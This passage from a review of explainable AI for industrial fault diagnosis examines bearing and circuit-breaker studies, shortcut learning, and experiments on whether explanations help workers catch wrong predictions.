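DENet's designers also trained a language model to turn these outputs into maintenance reports. Three specialists compared 100 pairs of reports and rated the trained model 4.50 out of 5 for technical accuracy, and the same model given only detailed instructions 3.54. They judged how well the reports used the evidence, but did not test whether the reports helped anyone reject a wrong diagnosis. All the damage in the three datasets was artificial, so it is also unknown how useful the check would be for bearings worn in service.

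### Past cases as evidence

*An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* supports each diagnosis with similar cases from the training data. The method stores a Grad-CAM map of the envelope spectrum for every training window. For a new window, it retrieves the cases with the most similar maps. In the published examples, an engineer sees four earlier spectra beside the new one, with the important frequencies highlighted, and can compare the peaks.

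One version of the search compares the whole map, while the other compares only bands around the diagnosed fault's frequency and its next two multiples. For an inner-race fault, the whole-map version retrieved cases in which the network gave little weight to the fault frequency, and the restricted version retrieved cases in which it gave that frequency high weight. The researchers considered the second set more intuitive, but it may also be less informative, because a search confined to the expected frequencies cannot reveal that the network relied on something else.

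The similarity measure was tested by removing the training windows closest to the test data and training new networks on the rest. Removing 40 per cent of the windows cut accuracy to 93.4 per cent with whole maps and 92.8 per cent with restricted maps, compared with 98.9 per cent after random removal. The removed windows were evidently useful for training, but removing the most typical examples of a fault would probably harm any classifier, so the result does not show that the four cases beside a diagnosis caused it. Most of the new errors were on inner-race faults, and the ranking may have removed more windows from that class than from the others.

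A more basic flaw for checking an alarm is that the search looks only among cases with the same label as the new diagnosis, so the engineer gets four supporting examples even when the diagnosis is wrong. Showing the closest cases from the other classes would give the engineer a chance to notice the mistake. The training and test windows also come from the same six bearings, so a convincing match may be the same bearing recorded at another time.

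### Faults that nobody has labelled

Owners of high-voltage circuit breakers, which interrupt current in the power grid, rarely have labelled examples of every fault. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* therefore trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, only on healthy switching operations. Large reconstruction errors signal a fault. A clustering algorithm then groups similar operations, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the groups so that integrated gradients can explain them.

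The researchers tested one breaker in a laboratory, using three accelerometers and a microphone. They imitated faults by changing the spring tension and thinning the damper oil. The autoencoder detected 275 of 280 faulty operations, and the clustering put 326 of all 340 operations in the right group. Because the autoencoder had trained on the 60 healthy operations, the test does not show how many false alarms it would raise on new healthy operations.

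The engineer receives a "diagnostics matrix" with four frequency bands and five 100-millisecond intervals. Timing is more informative here than in a window of bearing data because each recording follows a single switching operation. For a degraded damper, the matrix highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, which matches an extra vibration event at about 200 milliseconds. A specialist could ask which part of the mechanism moves at that moment.

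The matrix does not identify the faulty part, and it helps least with the conditions that the grouping confuses most often. Of the 14 operations put in the wrong group, 13 involved confusion between a weak spring alone and a weak spring with a degraded damper. The matrices for these two conditions also look alike, so they would direct an engineer to the spring without showing whether the damper needs work. The study included no test with maintenance staff.

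### Finding a false cue

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the classic example of a false cue. It compares two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy. Relevance maps showed that one recognised horses by the horse and rider, while the other relied mainly on a source tag printed on some of the photographs. Test accuracy did not reveal this because the test photographs had the tag too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as a common problem, since test sets often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.

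In bearing diagnosis, the closest case is the fully connected network that Decker and colleagues tested. It did almost perfectly on its training data but relied least on the outer-race frequency. At a new speed, only 48.7 per cent of its alarms were correct, little better than guessing in a dataset where 45 per cent of the signals were faulty. The attributions gave a warning that training accuracy did not, but they did not establish the physical source of the unrelated peaks the network used.

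A built-in design can raise the same kind of suspicion, as the temporal logic rules did by apparently relying on the test rig's resonances.

False cues are harder to recognise in vibration signals than in photographs. A source tag on a photograph of a horse is plainly not part of the horse, but a resonance is part of the fault signal and misleads only when the network is used on a machine with different resonant frequencies. An engineer who sees 2.87 kHz highlighted therefore has to know where that frequency comes from to judge whether it is a false cue.

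### What happens when people use explanations

The best evidence that explanations can help factory staff comes from visual inspection. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran a randomised experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker inspected 200 product images, and the total of 9,600 assessments implies 48 workers. Everyone saw the AI's quality score, and one group also saw heatmaps of suspected defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists each assessed 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal images.

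| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory heatmaps helped workers tell correct predictions from wrong ones without slowing them down. The radiologists became more accurate overall because they followed more of the correct predictions, but they also overruled fewer of the wrong ones. The factory result may not carry over to bearing diagnosis, because a factory worker can compare the highlighted component with a picture of a faultless product, while an engineer can't check a highlighted patch of a vibration map as directly.

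An experiment closer to machine maintenance found no clear benefit. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of hydraulic components with an automated aid. Each student completed 48 trials. In eight of them, the aid gave a wrong recommendation based on the wrong measurements or weights. The screen showed the weights, the decision rules, both or neither, depending on the trial.

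None of the displays significantly changed how often the students rejected wrong recommendations, how much they trusted the aid or how hard they found the work. This is discouraging because the errors were in the reasoning that the displays were meant to reveal. But each student saw only two errors per display, so the estimates are imprecise. With the feature weights, the odds of a correct rejection were 1.43 times those without an explanation, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 3.4. The researchers had also simplified the model and calculated the displayed weights themselves.

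Apak (2026) tested explanations with only three experienced operators in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*. Each operator worked through the same four simulated press faults with two interfaces, in either order. One gave plain warnings, and the other added causes and recommended actions. Apak reports steadier trust and a lower workload with explanations, but describes the differences in words instead of publishing the scores. With so few people and the same faults in both conditions, practice or individual habits could account for the differences.

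None of these experiments tested vibration attributions or wavelet kernels, and no published trial seems to have measured whether either helps a maintenance engineer reject a wrong bearing diagnosis. Papers nevertheless claim this benefit. The case-library paper, for example, says its examples improve "the model's trustworthiness for human users", but its researchers judged two examples themselves and tested no users. *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to evaluate explanation quality among the field's open questions.

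### Approval and use in a plant

*LiteInception* links explanation to approval more directly, arguing that black-box predictions cannot meet airworthiness certification requirements. It offers aircraft mechanics a "traceable evidence chain" of suspect sensors and flight segments, which could shorten an inspection after an alarm. But the system detects 83.24 per cent of faults, and its explanations cannot help mechanics with the roughly one in six it misses, because those faults raise no alarm.

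Vibration monitoring with explained results has been used on at least one working machine. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes a system on a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant, where staff had replaced the valve every year regardless of its condition. The researchers compared SHAP with an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate effects an engineer can plot and read. The boosting machine detected problems, explained its results, and used the least computing power of the supervised models they tried.

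Its explanations recovered the decision rule and identified the sensor axis that mattered most, which shows that the model had learned the rule. To learn whether the rule deserves trust, the plant would have to inspect valves after alarms, inspect some after periods without alarms, and record how worn they were.
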